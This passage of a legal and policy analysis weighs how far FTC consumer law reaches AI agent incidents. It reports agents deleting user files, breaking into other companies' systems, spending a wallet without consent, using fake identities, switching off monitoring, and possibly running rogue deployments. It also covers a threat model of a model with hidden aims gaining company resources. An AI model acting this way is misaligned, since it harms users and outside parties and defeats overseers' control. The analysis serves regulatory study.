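The wallet case comes closest to an ordinary consumer loss, but the model spent test tokens with no market value, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*. The FTC would have a much better case if the model had emptied the wallet of real money.

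The table leaves out incidents that stayed inside a company. It also leaves out failed attempts on the websites of the US Education Department's civil rights office and Canada's national archive. The research lab Transluce reported the attempts on both sites but could not confidently link the Canadian ones to OpenAI.

The count depends on how "incident" is defined. In July, developers complained that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without authorization, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written summary that should be read with some caution. Those developers were using the product and say they lost data, so the FTC could easily identify a consumer. The same is true of the lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on teenagers. Consumer law misses most of the disclosed cases in which a company lost control of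 a model during its own work, but that doesn't mean it misses most of the harm AI does.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also includes many cases with a user. METR collected 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It took 18 from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 public incidents happened during real use, but 21 of them come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, where the user may be an employee rather than a customer.

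### Why these incidents are not a sample of all risk

Developers decide where to look for incidents and, mostly, which ones to publish. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported 27 of these incidents, according to the complaint as described in YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that outside researchers had also found fewer than 80.

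Some incidents became public only because outsiders noticed them. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the German wiki, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Google confirmed its three intrusions after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. OpenAI said in its defence that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

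Companies also find incidents late. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI labeled two of its June cases "critical" but took months to find or disclose them. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were still investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Many of these may turn out to be minor.

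Nobody can calculate a reliable incident rate from such figures. Anthropic found its first three intrusions by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, or about one per 47,000 runs. That rate covers only one company's tests and the intrusions its reviewers recognized. OpenAI has said that its disclosures don't indicate how often its models misbehave. METR can't rule out that companies withheld or missed much more severe incidents.

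How companies search for incidents also affects how many they find that involve customers. Altman described OpenAI's review as covering agents' use of the internet during training and evaluation. Few customers take part in either, so a review like this will mostly find incidents that don't involve customers.

The absence of open-weight and foreign models from the table is even weaker evidence. A company that runs its own model can search its records, but one that publishes weights has no record of what other people do with them. No Chinese developer appears in the table, which may mean only that none has disclosed an incident. The table is good evidence that internal work can affect outsiders, but judging the risk in the other gaps requires looking at how capable the models in them are.

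### How far ahead internal models are

Stix and colleagues argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced AI systems will first exist inside the companies that develop them, partly because a company has a model before it can sell it. AI researchers are also scarce and expensive, so a company with a model that can do their work has good reason to use it to develop the next model. That would increase the company's lead, which it could protect by releasing less for competitors to use. Stix and colleagues therefore thought that companies might keep a growing number of systems for internal use only, perhaps without ever releasing them.

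They described two dangers. A model with hidden aims could help build its successors while gaining access to more of the company's resources. A company could also automate its research so successfully, and with so little outside scrutiny, that it became powerful enough to threaten democratic institutions. Section 5 of the FTC Act would be close to useless against either danger, because neither depends on dealings with customers.

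The argument about incentives is less certain than the one about timing. Frontier companies need revenue to pay for chips, and a customer who can't buy one company's best model may go to a competitor. In 2025, Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their models internally.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

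METR did not think agents could keep a rogue deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down. It also thought routine monitoring could have caught all 44 of its cases, because it found none in which an agent had effectively disabled monitoring. This view of monitoring may already be out of date, since OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to switch monitoring off.

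#### The delay before release

The time a model spends inside a company varies widely. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran partly on an internal version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the complaints about deleted files suggest that customers were already using GPT-5.6 that month. The other model in the test was an internal research model that YAC News describes as comparable in scale.

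Those agents seem to have been dangerous because of the conditions they were tested under, not because they were many months ahead of anything on the market. OpenAI was testing them on hacking, with weaker safeguards than usual, in an environment it believed was isolated. Internal use can therefore be riskier than public use even when the models are about equally capable. A law that covered internal models only when they were much more capable than public ones would miss this risk.

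The difference may be larger now. The California Attorney General alleges in a lawsuit that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. OpenAI's own statements give this some support. In September the company delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. OpenAI said the model was much better at completing tasks but had taken unauthorized actions.

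Delaying the release was cautious and protected customers, but it also kept the model longer in internal use, where consumer law has the least effect. State safety statutes at least require the largest developers to do some reporting on internal use.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Closed models usually reach a given level of ability before open-weight models, which anyone can download. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the overall leaders on average. It compared when open and closed models reached the same score on an index that combines many benchmarks. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the lag at four to eight months.

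If the lag is still three to eight months, then sometime between October 2026 and March 2027 people will be able to download a model as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. These dates are rough because both estimates of the lag are older than the models in the attack, and because a developer can train a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally good at a long, complicated task.

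Even eight months is short compared with how long consumer enforcement can take. The FTC sued Rite Aid about three years after the company stopped using its facial recognition system. If the FTC took that long to act on a closed model, open-weight models of similar ability would probably have been available for most of that time, and nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

The lag between closed and free models gives people some warning. Testers can study what a closed model can do, and companies can fix the weaknesses it finds in their software before a free model can find them too. So the risks from the newest abilities arise mainly in internal and commercial models, and open weights spread much the same abilities a little later to people whom nobody supervises.

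#### Safeguards that survive a release

How much this matters depends partly on which safeguards users can remove. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a poor safeguard once the weights are published, because users can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. The models did about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on the unfiltered data. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning of up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological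 threats.

This weakens a publisher's excuse that no safeguard is worth adding because users can strip it out. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and the experiment used models far smaller than those at the frontier. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to find and fix mistakes.

### Who publishes the leading open weights

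The problems of free releases and foreign developers overlap a great deal. By the end of 2025, most of the strongest open-weight language models came from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi). American companies also released open-weight models. OpenAI, for example, published two in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2.

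Downloads were more evenly divided. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers had recently overtaken American ones on Hugging Face, with about 17% of downloads to the Americans' 16% or so. Individuals, international groups and developers in other countries accounted for much of the rest. These figures show that Americans who want a free model often have a Chinese one to choose from. They don't measure danger, since one skilled user can do more damage than thousands of students.

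With most of the strongest free models, then, the FTC would face both problems at once, as it would with DeepSeek's R1.

There is also much less independent evidence about what happens inside Chinese laboratories. All four companies in METR's exercise were American. Tests of a Chinese model's published weights won't show whether its developer lost control of it earlier.

### How near nonprofits are to the frontier

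No charity or university trains models with close to as much computing power as frontier developers use. The Allen Institute for AI used a little over 1% of the state statutes' threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train its largest Olmo 2 model. In September 2025, the Swiss public universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 6% of the threshold.

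Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. Apertus therefore used about a third as much computing power as GPT-4, a commercial model released two and a half years earlier. Better methods can make up for some of the difference, and computing power is only an approximate measure of ability. Still, a nonprofit that wanted to catch up would need far more money than research grants usually provide.

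The nonprofit exclusion therefore currently shields very little frontier training from the FTC. Charities are generally far from the frontier. The OpenAI Foundation is the obvious exception, but it controls a for-profit company that the FTC can sue.

Nonprofits matter more as testers than as developers. METR supplied much of the outside evidence about internal models, and its mistakes could mislead a lot of people. But the testers in several of the 2026 incidents were not nonprofits. Irregular, a start-up, was running the tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke into other companies' systems, and the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's model when it used fake identities on the maintainer.

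A commercial tester also has customers, the developers that pay it. If it falsely promised them an isolated environment, the FTC could treat them as misled businesses, even though no member of the public had bought anything. Meta attributed its own incident to a misconfiguration, which doesn't by itself show that anyone made a false promise.

### Whether one order could cover a whole company

One argument that the gaps are unimportant is that four companies were responsible for every incident in the table, and all four seek profit and have millions of customers. On this view, the FTC needs only one good case against each company over something the company told or sold to its customers. The resulting order would bind everyone who works there, including the staff who test unreleased models, so the FTC wouldn't need a separate theory for internal testing.

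Under court rulings, the FTC can prohibit more than the exact conduct it proved. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), the company had advertised a shaving cream by appearing to shave sandpaper with it, but the "sandpaper" was a sheet of plexiglass covered with sand. The Supreme Court let the FTC forbid similar fake demonstrations for any of the company's products.

In *Sears, Roebuck & Co. v. FTC* (1982), the Ninth Circuit similarly upheld an order that covered Sears's advertising for all major home appliances. Sears had falsely advertised that one of its dishwashers could clean dishes without pre-rinsing. The court considered how deliberate the claims had been and how easily Sears could make similar claims about other appliances.

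But the order has to fit the violation. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), a coat maker had used the name "Alpacuna" for cloth that contained no vicuña, an expensive wool. The Supreme Court gave the FTC wide discretion over remedies but said that courts could reject a remedy with "no reasonable relation to the unlawful practices found to exist". It sent the case back for the FTC to consider whether a remedy short of banning the name would be enough.

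In the dishwasher case, Sears's false advertising about a dishwasher justified an order that also covered its advertising for refrigerators. It would not have justified an order about safety in Sears's warehouses.

#### What different violations would justify

If the FTC proved only that OpenAI had falsely advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, it could get an order covering safety claims about all of OpenAI's products, but it would be very unlikely to get one requiring the company to isolate experimental hacking agents. States that want to restrict self-improving models face the same obstacle.

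The FTC could seek a broader order if it proved that OpenAI had misled business customers about how it supervised its experiments. KPBS reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. If OpenAI had told customers that it watched those agents constantly, requiring it to monitor them and let an outside assessor check the monitoring would relate closely to the false claim. Such an order would cover tests of models that no customer had used.

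After a trial, the FTC would have to define those duties precisely, or a court might throw out the order, as one did in the LabMD case. The FTC would also have to repeat the effort for each company, since an order against OpenAI doesn't bind Google.

A company-wide order can therefore cover internal use, but only if the violation was related to internal use. In the testing cases, the FTC would still need a false statement to customers about the tests or an injury to consumers from them, so the objection does not remove the need to find consumers.

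A settlement can avoid part of this problem because the company consents to the terms. Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC also covers Instagram and WhatsApp, and requires the company to review the privacy risks of new products before introducing them. This is probably the closest the FTC has come to supervising product development at a large technology company. But both the charges and the duties concerned privacy, and the FTC had unusual leverage because it accused Facebook of violating a 2012 order.

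Seven years passed between those two Facebook orders. If the FTC took as long to respond to an AI developer that broke its first order, the models in the original case would be obsolete by then.

California's nuisance claim does not require connecting OpenAI's testing to its advertising. The Associated Press reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices. If he proves that its testing endangers the public, the testing itself will be the violation, and an order to make it safer will clearly relate to what he proved.
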